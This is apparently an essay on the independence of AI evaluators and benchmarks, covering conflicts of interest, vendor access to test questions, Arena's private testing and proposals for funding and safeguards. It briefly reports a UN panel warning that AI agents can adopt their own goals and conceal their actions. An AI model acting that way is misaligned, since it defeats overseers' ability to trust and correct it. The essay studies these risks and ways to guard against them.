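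*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and advises on technical projects, including the rating method. It also says Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, is SaferAI's main funder and an observer on Anthropic's board, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The essay includes no response from SaferAI.

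Some of the essay's figures are unreliable, which is a reason to seek SaferAI's own account. The essay calls $37.8 billion "roughly seven times" $336 million, but it is more than 110 times as much. It also says that SaferAI downgraded Anthropic three times, but the scores it lists show only two falls, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5.

Even two downgrades are hard to explain if SaferAI was trying to please Anthropic. The essay accepts that the ratings appear rigorous, with a published method and specific criticism. But it also says that Anthropic consistently ranks first, and falling scores are weak evidence on whether the adviser's input affected the ranking. A method could give every company low scores and still favor the practices Anthropic prefers. Anthropic might equally rank first because its risk management is the least bad.

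SaferAI could make this much easier to judge by publishing the adviser's comments on the method and saying which ones it accepted. Outsiders could then recalculate the ratings without those changes. A published conflict-of-interest policy would also help. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also does paid work for AI developers, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its total. Outsiders can hold an organisation to a specific rule like this, although a revenue limit would not cover an adviser who gives time instead of money.

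### Conflicts on the UN's AI panel

An expert can have a conflict of interest without working for an AI company. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They write yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can issue briefs on urgent subjects. According to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, members serve for three years, unpaid and in a personal capacity.

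The panel published its first brief, about the Hugging Face break-in, on September 21, 2026. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the panel warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Four days later, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

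The UN's *FAQ* says that panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, and that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies, including recusal, where necessary. Kahl considers this a good example of how to appoint leading experts who have other commitments.

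The public has had little means of checking for conflicts of interest on the UN Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's first report contained no declarations of individual members' interests, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues pointed out in July 2026 in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. It named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the UN panel publish individual declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal.

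Declarations of board members' financial ties to AI companies and their investors would take little effort and would answer much of the criticism of these boards. Many donors to AI safety research have also invested in AI companies, so excluding everyone connected to those donors would rule out a large part of a small field. Declarations would let readers distinguish a member who owns shares in Anthropic from one whose university once received a grant from an Anthropic investor.

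It is also unclear which way such ties would push the panel. The brief on the break-in was unfavourable to OpenAI. But donors who fund research on catastrophic risk might want the panel to emphasise that subject, even if they do not want to protect any company. Tucker and colleagues complain that the first report gave much more attention to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members, although they do not doubt those members' integrity.

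Under the rules of the IPCC (2024), a person has a conflict of interest only if a current interest could let them gain directly and materially from what the panel concludes. Strong opinions don't count, which is useful because nearly every expert worth appointing has them. The definition is also narrow, so a researcher who left an AI company last month and sold all their shares would probably have no conflict, but might still be reluctant to criticise former colleagues.

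Governments can also create conflicts of interest. When the UN General Assembly appointed its artificial intelligence panel, Ukraine abstained and objected to Russia's nominee. Ukraine's representative said the nominee helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

### Whether vendors should have seats at all

Vendors' employees can warn an evaluator that its token budget or harness will make a model look less capable than it is. They can also say which records their company keeps, so that the evaluator doesn't write a standard nobody could check. And an employee who has heard an evaluator explain a flaw can report it directly to the engineers who can fix it.

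The objection to giving vendors seats is that their employees help write the standard by which the vendors will later be judged. Even an honest engineer who has spent years building one kind of safeguard may believe it is the best kind, and may regard a test that the company's product fails as unrealistic. Vendors with seats also gain an advantage over competitors without them.

The European Union took the strict approach with the scientific panel that supports its AI Act. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) barred anyone employed by or under contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, both when applying and throughout the term. Candidates also had to declare the relevant interests of close family members. The Anthropic researcher who reportedly advises SaferAI could not sit on this panel. Read literally, the rule would also exclude many independent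 evaluators, because they sign contracts with providers to get access to models.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, had opposed industry ties on the panel. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies would challenge decisions in court if the panel were not objectively impartial, and that the Commission could not realistically manage conflicts of interest in a field where companies had spent heavily on think tanks and universities. The legal argument is strong for a panel that helps enforce a law, but weaker for a private rater such as SaferAI, which can't fine anyone. A private rater's reputation still depends on looking impartial, however.

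Evaluators can get most of what vendors know without giving them advisory board seats. They could publish a draft method, invite every vendor to comment in writing, and publish the comments with their own replies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a similar arrangement for the UN panel, in which a separate advisory council could review the yearly report and add footnotes. Readers would see the disagreement while the scientists kept control of the text.

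Some information, such as details of an unreleased model, is too sensitive for a public comment. An evaluator could ask a vendor's engineers about it in private and still exclude them from decisions about what to test, how to weigh the results and what counts as a pass. This would keep nearly all the practical benefits of a seat, though it would not suit a vendor that wanted the seat mainly for influence.

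### OpenAI's expert council

Outside experts who advise an AI company join its meetings but have no authority over its products. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI announced one such board to advise it on how ChatGPT and its video app Sora affect people's mental health. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says members will also ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It promises regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and states that OpenAI remains responsible for its decisions.

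Before formally creating the council, OpenAI consulted individual members about parental controls. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents if a teenager appeared to be in distress, and their feedback changed the tone of the messages. These are worthwhile improvements, and an expert on adolescent psychology may well write a better warning to parents than a software engineer would.

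But OpenAI had already decided to build parental controls. Its announcement does not give the council the right to delay a launch, demand data or publish advice that OpenAI rejects. OpenAI said it would keep sharing the results of the work, which leaves the company to choose what to share.

OpenAI also chose the members. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* pointed out an obvious gap for a council meant to advise on how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. The clinicians in OpenAI's Global Physician Network may partly fill it. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* listed eight members at the launch, including experts from Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's page named six, none from either university, and did not explain the change. There may be an innocent reason, such as a new job or a lack of time. A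 charter requiring OpenAI to announce departures would have avoided this uncertainty.

An earlier OpenAI board did publish its advice. In April 2025, while planning to change its legal structure, OpenAI appointed a commission to advise on its philanthropy. Click2Houston's *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers* (2025) quoted critics who called the commission "a calculated distraction" from how OpenAI was using its charitable assets. In July, AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025) reported that the advisers wanted a nonprofit to stay in control because the technology was "too consequential" to leave to a corporation alone. OpenAI had announced in May that its nonprofit would keep control, so the advisers were supporting a decision the company had already made.

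OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is part of the company's governing structure and can halt the release of a model. But Nathan Calvin of the AI policy nonprofit Encode told Fortune (2025) that the company's commitments could "just be the words on paper". He was cautiously optimistic, provided the committee could hire staff. Without its own staff, the committee would have to rely on the company to tell it when to halt a release.

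### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google's best-known outside AI council was the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on March 26, 2019. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

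The council had no power to stop a product and never had the chance to try. The dispute was entirely about whom Google had appointed. Google picked the members itself, without an open call or a published procedure for objections, so employees who disliked a choice could only campaign against it. A fair procedure might not have satisfied them, but it would have given Google a way to settle the dispute without closing the council.

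Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up a stronger AI ethics board in 2018. The board voted on proposals and published reports. In 2019, it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature at that time.

Three years later, Axon asked the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. The board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop Taser drones for schools, a much broader use than the one the board had rejected. Smith paused the project three days later, and nine board members resigned, saying they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner.

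The board's vote did not prevent the announcement. The members' public objections probably contributed to the pause, but criticism from others was also widespread, so it is hard to say how much difference the board made. Outsiders could see from the vote that Axon had gone against its own experts. If the members' advice had been confidential, Smith could have announced the drones without the public knowing that most of the board had opposed even a small trial.

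A company may accept advice and later stop following it. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, a feature Axon had agreed in 2019 to hold back.

### What a company gives up

A company that joins an evaluator's advisory board usually contributes its name, some staff time and some information. It does not have to accept the evaluator's findings, fix the faults it learns about or open its systems to testing. It can normally leave at any time.

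A company that creates its own board gives up slightly more, because it has to tell the members something about its plans and they can resign in public. Resignation is a weak threat for most advisers, since a company can usually replace them and each can resign only once. It worked better at Axon because nine members left together over a single, widely reported decision.

Companies could give their advisory boards much more influence without letting outsiders run the business. For example, OpenAI could let its well-being council publish its recommendations and promise to answer each one within 60 days. If OpenAI launched a feature the council had advised against, parents could read the experts' objection and the company's reasons before deciding whether to let a child use it.

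## Vendors that own, pay for or see the tests in advance

Access agreements govern what an evaluator learns about a vendor, but the vendor can also learn about the evaluator's test. It may pay for the test and receive the questions, or record them when the evaluator sends them to its servers. It can then train its model on the answers, or compare several versions of the model and keep the one that scores best. If it can take the test in private, it can also publish a good result and withhold the others.

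A test score is useful because it predicts how a model will do on new problems. Suppose a model can solve 30% of new problems but has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 problems in a test. It will score about 44%, because it gets those 20 right and solves 24 of the other 80. A reader who sees only the score can't tell it apart from a model that can solve 44% of new problems.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

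In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to disclose that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath.

Epoch AI published the terms the following month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the test. It owned them all and had the solutions to all but a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI could study problems that its competitors could not see.

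Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before the November announcement and received permission in time for the launch of o3, so for about six weeks readers did not know that an AI company had funded the test. The more than 60 mathematicians who contributed problems believed, according to The Decoder, that their work would stay confidential and that only Epoch AI would use it. Epoch AI accepted responsibility for this, because its contract did not stop it from telling them that the sponsor was an AI company.

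Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Nothing Epoch disclosed suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not read it or check that OpenAI had kept it. A promise not to train on the problems also allows other uses, such as choosing between two versions of a model by their FrontierMath scores.

As a check, OpenAI was to receive the 50 holdout problems without the solutions, so that Epoch AI could compare a model's results on them with its results on the rest. But Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set in January, so nobody could have used it to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it. In *bruce's Shortform*, a forum user drew attention to a statement by Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer that the set did not exist yet.

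Fifty problems are also too few to detect modest cheating. If a model could solve 25% of each set without having seen the answers, chance would often produce a gap of 7 percentage points between the two scores, and sometimes one of 13. A model could therefore have memorised the answers to about 40 of the other 250 problems without the gap looking clearly suspicious. OpenAI also had the text of the held-out problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them, though that would almost certainly have been deliberate.

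Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. The promises addressed the secrecy but did not commit Epoch AI to retaining ownership of future problem sets or withholding them from a sponsor. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set.

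### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

A vendor can benefit from seeing a test in advance without owning or funding it. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. The probability that one model beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in 75% of votes.

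*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 vendors. It found that some vendors had tested several versions of a model under disguised names and published only the score of the version they preferred. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period, but found none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images was included.

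Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they started the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show a Cohere model to users less often than rival models.

Each contest also gives the vendor a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. To test whether this data helps, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared each with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time. The copy whose training mixture was 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but did slightly worse on a test of general knowledge.

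Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored that experiment. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would gain 26 points on the live leaderboard, but it is still good evidence that the data is useful.

### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a vendor submits two copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and luck in the voting gives each copy either 1190 or 1210 with equal probability. If the vendor publishes only the better result, it will publish 1210 three quarters of the time and 1190 the rest. The published score will average 1205, five points above the model's true score.

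In practice, errors are closer to a bell curve. The next table assumes that the vendor tests identical copies with a true score of 1200 and that each result has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 points.

| Copies tested in private | Average of the best score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 0 |
| 2 | 1206 | 6 |
| 5 | 1212 | 12 |
| 10 | 1215 | 15 |
| 27 | 1220 | 20 |
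| 50 | 1222 | 22 |

A standard error of 10 is realistic for a model with relatively few votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. But a vendor that can publish the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

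The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulations are hard to rely on because they give a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes. This is plausible for near-identical versions, because more votes make each score more precise. If the standard error were 5, half the value in the table, 50 copies would inflate the score by about 11 points.

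But versions of a model usually differ in quality as well as luck. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation treated both as bias. Suppose the true scores of ten versions also vary, with a typical spread of 10 points around 1200. The best result will then average about 1222, but half of the extra 22 points will come from real quality. If Arena tested the winner again with new votes, the winner would average about 1211.

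Arena considers the part of the score gain that comes from choosing a better model a benefit, since a good benchmark should help vendors find their best model. That is reasonable if customers want the same things as Arena's voters. But a vendor with ten attempts will still tend to outrank an equally capable vendor with one, and the gap can be large. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

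### What Arena changed

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any vendor could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. It still promised some changes, including marking a model's score as provisional if the vendor had tested more than ten versions at once. The score would stay provisional until Arena had collected 2,000 new votes after the model's release.

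Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, goes further by marking every privately tested model's score as preliminary until there are enough new votes, however many versions the vendor tried. It no longer specifies how many votes are enough. A vendor that wants a score before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena also lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to users, when its official list of retired models had only 47.

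New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but only gradually if Arena keeps counting the old ones. With ten identical copies, the 15 points of inflation would fall to about 8 once the winning copy had as many new votes as old, and to about 4 once it had three times as many new votes as old.

Arena did not accept the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every score. Under its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, vendors can still test several versions privately, receive the results and the users' conversations, and withdraw a version before its test is complete. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once Arena has started it. Readers can reasonably trust a settled score as a measurement, but they won't know how many attempts came before it.

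### Hidden prompts in AILuminate

MLCommons has more reason than most evaluators to keep its questions secret, because vendors help write its safety test. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first full version, has co-authors employed by NVIDIA, Meta and Google. Companies that sponsored the work could also choose to have their systems included in the first public results.

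The AILuminate test has two sets of 12,000 prompts in each language, one for vendors to practise on and one for official grades. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the sets are balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. The official test uses hidden prompts and a private AI model to judge the answers. The vendor receives its grades but no record of individual prompts. Even members of MLCommons cannot see the data used to train the judge.

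This design limits the benefit of picking the best of many scores. A vendor can run the practice test repeatedly, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing the results, and the vendor can't take the official test on demand. If a model version does well on the practice test by luck, that luck won't carry over to the official test, which uses different prompts.

Ghosh and colleagues also set out rules for vendors. A vendor must not use tricks that raise the grade without making the system safer, such as training it to refuse any question on a tested subject. The system it advertises must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. If a vendor breaks a rule, even by accident, MLCommons can publicly correct the record or permanently ban the system.

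Vendors can still learn a lot from the practice test, which shows them how the judge classified each answer. One version of it uses the same private judge as the official test. The licence forbids training on the practice prompts, but MLCommons did not include canaries, which are unique pieces of text that a model could repeat only if it had trained on them. When a vendor hosts its own model, even the hidden prompts pass through its servers. MLCommons tells vendors not to record them. It also periodically adds new prompts to see whether systems do worse on those than on the old ones, a check that would work even if a vendor lied about its records.

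MLCommons responded to a question about conflicts of interest by citing its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside companies to write prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. The last argument is weak, because a company about to launch a product may care more about its current grade than the benchmark's long-term reputation.

Vendors can also keep their systems out of the published results. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for inclusion but do not appear, because their makers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. Under a policy it announced in 2025, MLCommons gives developers notice and a practice test before including their systems. If a vendor can still opt out after a bad practice result, it can avoid having a poor score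 published, although MLCommons names the missing systems.

### Blind data at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not give vendors the questions in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026. NIST takes unpublished datasets from organisations that hold them and models from vendors that volunteer, then runs the models on the data in a closed environment. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tasks: interpreting measurements from tiny semiconductor devices called quantum dots (641 trials), checking variations in the human genome (10,000 trials), and recognising emergencies in images (3,000 trials).

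NIST posts the results for all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them. A vendor that submitted ten versions would therefore have ten public scores. It would still see how each version compared with its competitors' systems, and could use the scores to guide its next attempt. The programme's road map (NIST (2026)) does not mention a limit on submissions. But a vendor would learn far less from a few scores than OpenAI could from the problems and solutions it received from Epoch AI.

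An organisation that supplies a dataset knows what is in it, so NIST will need to watch for companies that supply both a dataset and a model. The programme is at an early stage. It launched with results from only one model, and none of its first tasks assesses whether a chatbot is safe.

Vendors may also hesitate to hand over their best models, although NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect them as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. Software that lets someone analyse data without seeing or copying it could solve this. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI, has agreed to develop such methods with the nonprofit OpenMined. If they work for frontier models, a vendor could keep its model private and the evaluator its questions.

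### Terms that would protect a test

An agreement between a vendor and an evaluator should include the following terms:

1. The evaluator owns the questions and solutions. If the vendor insists on owning what it paid for, the evaluator can still use them to test any model and share them with other evaluators.
2. The vendor promises in writing not to use the questions for training, tuning or choosing between versions. The evaluator can check this with canaries, new questions and records of who opened the files.
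3. The evaluator has a holdout set before it publishes the first score, and keeps both the questions and the solutions from the vendor. If the questions have to pass through the vendor's servers, the evaluator replaces them regularly.
4. The evaluator discloses who paid and who can see the questions when it first publishes the test. It tells outside contributors before they start work.
5. Every vendor has the same limit on private runs. Singh and colleagues suggest no more than three versions at a time.
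6. The evaluator publishes every run, including those the vendor withdrew.

Vendors will probably resist the last term most. If every poor result from an unfinished model became public, some vendors would stop submitting early versions, and evaluators would lose the chance to find faults before launch. The evaluator could instead wait until the vendor releases a model, then publish the number of versions tested and all their scores. If it published only the number, readers could still estimate how much of the highest score was luck, though testing the released model on new questions would give them a better estimate.

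## How evaluators' independence is protected

Hiding test questions stops a company from preparing for them, but evaluators may still hesitate to report a bad result. They may worry about losing a fee, embarrassing former colleagues, being sued or not being invited back. Most safeguards address only one of these worries. For example, paying evaluators through an intermediary fund can protect their fee, but it does not remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year.

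### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that safeguards can change what inspectors report comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to its pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as AI vendors often do.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They divided 473 plants into two groups at random. One group carried on as before. For the other group, they changed four things:

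1. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

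Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke and dust, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

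Plants in the second group also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' readings varied). This is a modest change for a typical plant, but the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The researchers had not changed the pollution limits or penalties, but the plants had lost much of their ability to hide violations from a regulator that could punish them.

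The Gujarat experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. An AI company that only sent its payments through a third party could not cite the experiment as evidence that its evaluator would become more truthful, because the back-checks may have mattered as much as the payment arrangements.

The less often reports are rechecked, the larger the penalty needed to deter an evaluator from softening one. Suppose an evaluator could gain $300,000 in future work by softening a report. If a second team rechecks one report in five and notices the softening half the time, the chance of being caught is one in ten, and the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh the gain. A nonprofit with a budget of $1 million could not pay that. If the second team rechecked every report, the chance would rise to one in two, and a penalty just above $600,000 would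 be enough. Rechecking would also reveal honest mistakes and unconscious leniency, which penalties do little to deter.

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a test, are harder to arrange for AI models than for factory chimneys. The second team needs the same version of the model, the same tools and a similar token budget, and the vendor has to keep all of these available. For example, nobody could have repeated a test of the main model in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Most AI companies can also refuse to admit an evaluator, whereas the factories in Gujarat were legally required to admit an auditor.

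### Pooled funds and the fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation of payer and evaluator for AI. Their plan covers independent verification organisations, which are licensed or designated to check AI systems against set criteria. One public or nonprofit body would decide which organisations qualified. A separately governed fund administrator would collect money from AI companies, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the administrator.

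A company with a new model would pay a fee in advance, based on how much work the evaluation would likely involve. Qualified evaluators would submit plans for the work. A committee would first discard the plans that fell short on expertise, staffing or security, then compare the costs of the rest, so a weak evaluator could not win by charging less. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it could not name a replacement.

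The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed each stage of the plan, and the fee would be the same whether the findings were good or bad. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out paying more for finding more failures, which would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for incident investigations and repeat tests, which could serve as the AI equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks. Neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto the use of this reserve.

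The plan depends on a law that makes companies pay and on several institutions that do not yet exist. Companies could set up a voluntary fund sooner, and Meta's Oversight Board shows how one might protect the people it pays. Meta funds the board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, through a trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take the money back, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract can end early. Members can therefore criticise Meta without risking their current pay, but the board's long-term future still depends on Meta adding money to the trust from time to time.

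Compulsory fees reduce industry's influence but may not eliminate it. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new medicines since 1992, an arrangement that Kalkar and colleagues recommend as a model. Congress renews these fees every five years, after the regulator negotiates the terms with the industry. An AI fund renewed the same way would let companies bargain every five years over how evaluators spend the money.

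Evaluators would also depend on the administrator for their next assignment. That should be healthier than depending on a vendor, provided the administrator rewards accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues want the administrator to consider reviews of an evaluator's past work when assigning new jobs. An administrator with strong political views could still favour evaluators who shared them, and Kalkar and colleagues leave the question of how to manage such ideological conflicts to further research. Some of the authors are at organisations that work on AI evaluation and might one day bid for the fund's money, so they have some interest in its creation.

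### The Health Effects Institute

Joint funding by government and industry has worked for decades in research on air pollution. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor industry. One committee chooses the studies and another judges the finished work, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

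The institute faced a difficult test in the late 1990s, when the EPA was using two large American studies that linked fine-particle pollution to earlier deaths to justify tighter limits. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the underlying data, which included confidential health information. The institute commissioned a separate team to reanalyse both studies with access to the original data. The team's report in 2000 largely confirmed the results, so carmakers had helped pay for evidence that supported stricter pollution rules.

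Joint funding by the EPA and the carmakers probably helped keep the research independent. They often wanted different answers, so each had a reason to object if the other tried to influence the work. The AI Safety Fund has philanthropic donors as well as companies, but the companies' own industry body manages it. Such a fund's independence would be much more convincing if a government paid half the cost and had an equal say in appointing the managers.

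The institute is a better precedent for funding than for access, because researchers can measure the air beside a road without a carmaker's permission but need the developer's help to inspect an unreleased AI model. A joint fund would also be vulnerable if the government stopped paying, because the companies would then be its only large funders.

### Shares, friendships and future jobs

A pooled fund protects an organisation's income but doesn't address the personal interests of its evaluators. The table lists the main safeguards that apply to individuals.

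| Safeguard | Pressure it addresses | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden ties that readers would want to take into account | The evaluator still has the tie, and readers may not know how much it matters |
| Recusal of shareholders | The prospect of losing money after a critical report | It does not cover friends, former colleagues or shares in a rival |
| Rotation | Growing loyalty to the people an evaluator works beside | New staff have to learn the vendor's systems, and replacements are scarce |
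| Cooling-off period | The hope of a job at the vendor | It limits careers and makes recruitment harder |
| Ban on selling repairs or advice | The hope of further business from the vendor | It does not cover services sold to the vendor's customers |

Disclosure works best when someone other than the evaluator decides which relationships must be disclosed. Charnock and colleagues point out that American audit firms must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably affect their independence. They do this before they accept a client and again every year. Most AI evaluators still decide for themselves which relationships to disclose.

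Recusal is easier to apply to shares than to friendships, because a person either owns shares or does not. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, applies recusal to anyone who directly owns equity in the company under evaluation or whose immediate family member does. The rule does not cover people with shares in a competitor, who could profit from a harsh report, or people who sold their shares just before starting the evaluation. It can also exclude useful people for a long time, since former employees of a private company may struggle to sell their shares.

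Rotating staff requires more people than most evaluators have. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years, which is easy for a firm with thousands of accountants. METR's small team at Anthropic would have been hard to replace, because newcomers would have had to learn systems that few outsiders had seen. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, as a substitute, co-workers based outside the company periodically review the findings. This would cost less, but the reviewers would need to see the evidence. After METR's first assessment at Anthropic, most of the evaluator's colleagues could not read the full report.

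Cooling-off periods can also make it harder to recruit evaluators. A senior American bank examiner generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to wait both before joining a company they have audited and before auditing a company they have left. Charnock and colleagues would also consider restricting moves to the evaluated company's competitors, to help protect trade secrets. A young researcher might hesitate to take an evaluation job that closed off much of the industry for a year afterwards. Good pay would make the restriction easier to accept. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, but a nonprofit cannot match the shares that an AI company offers.

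The ban on selling repairs or advice comes from financial auditing. In 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same principle to AI. An evaluator that also sold repairs might judge a company leniently to win the repair contract, and would later have to evaluate its own work.

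A narrow ban could miss a larger conflict, such as Accenture's sale of Claude-based services to other businesses. American audit rules also restrict direct business relationships between auditors and their clients. A similar rule for AI would probably disqualify Accenture because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic. The rule would also exclude many large consulting firms, which are among the few organisations that could supply hundreds of evaluators quickly.

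### Standards that evaluators have written

Evaluators have begun to set out the conditions they need. Stosz and colleagues (2025) wrote the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, to which METR also contributed. As Adan and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 asks whether a particular evaluation met a set of minimum conditions:

- The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally has access to its internal workings.
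- It has enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly.
- It controls the scope of the evaluation, the methods and the presentation of the results.
- It is open about its methods.

These conditions address a common way to weaken an evaluation without censoring it, by giving evaluators too little time or access to find anything. Had they applied to the OpenAI investigation after the Hugging Face break-in, they would have exposed two problems at the start. The visit lasted only two days, and the questions excluded OpenAI's own safeguards.

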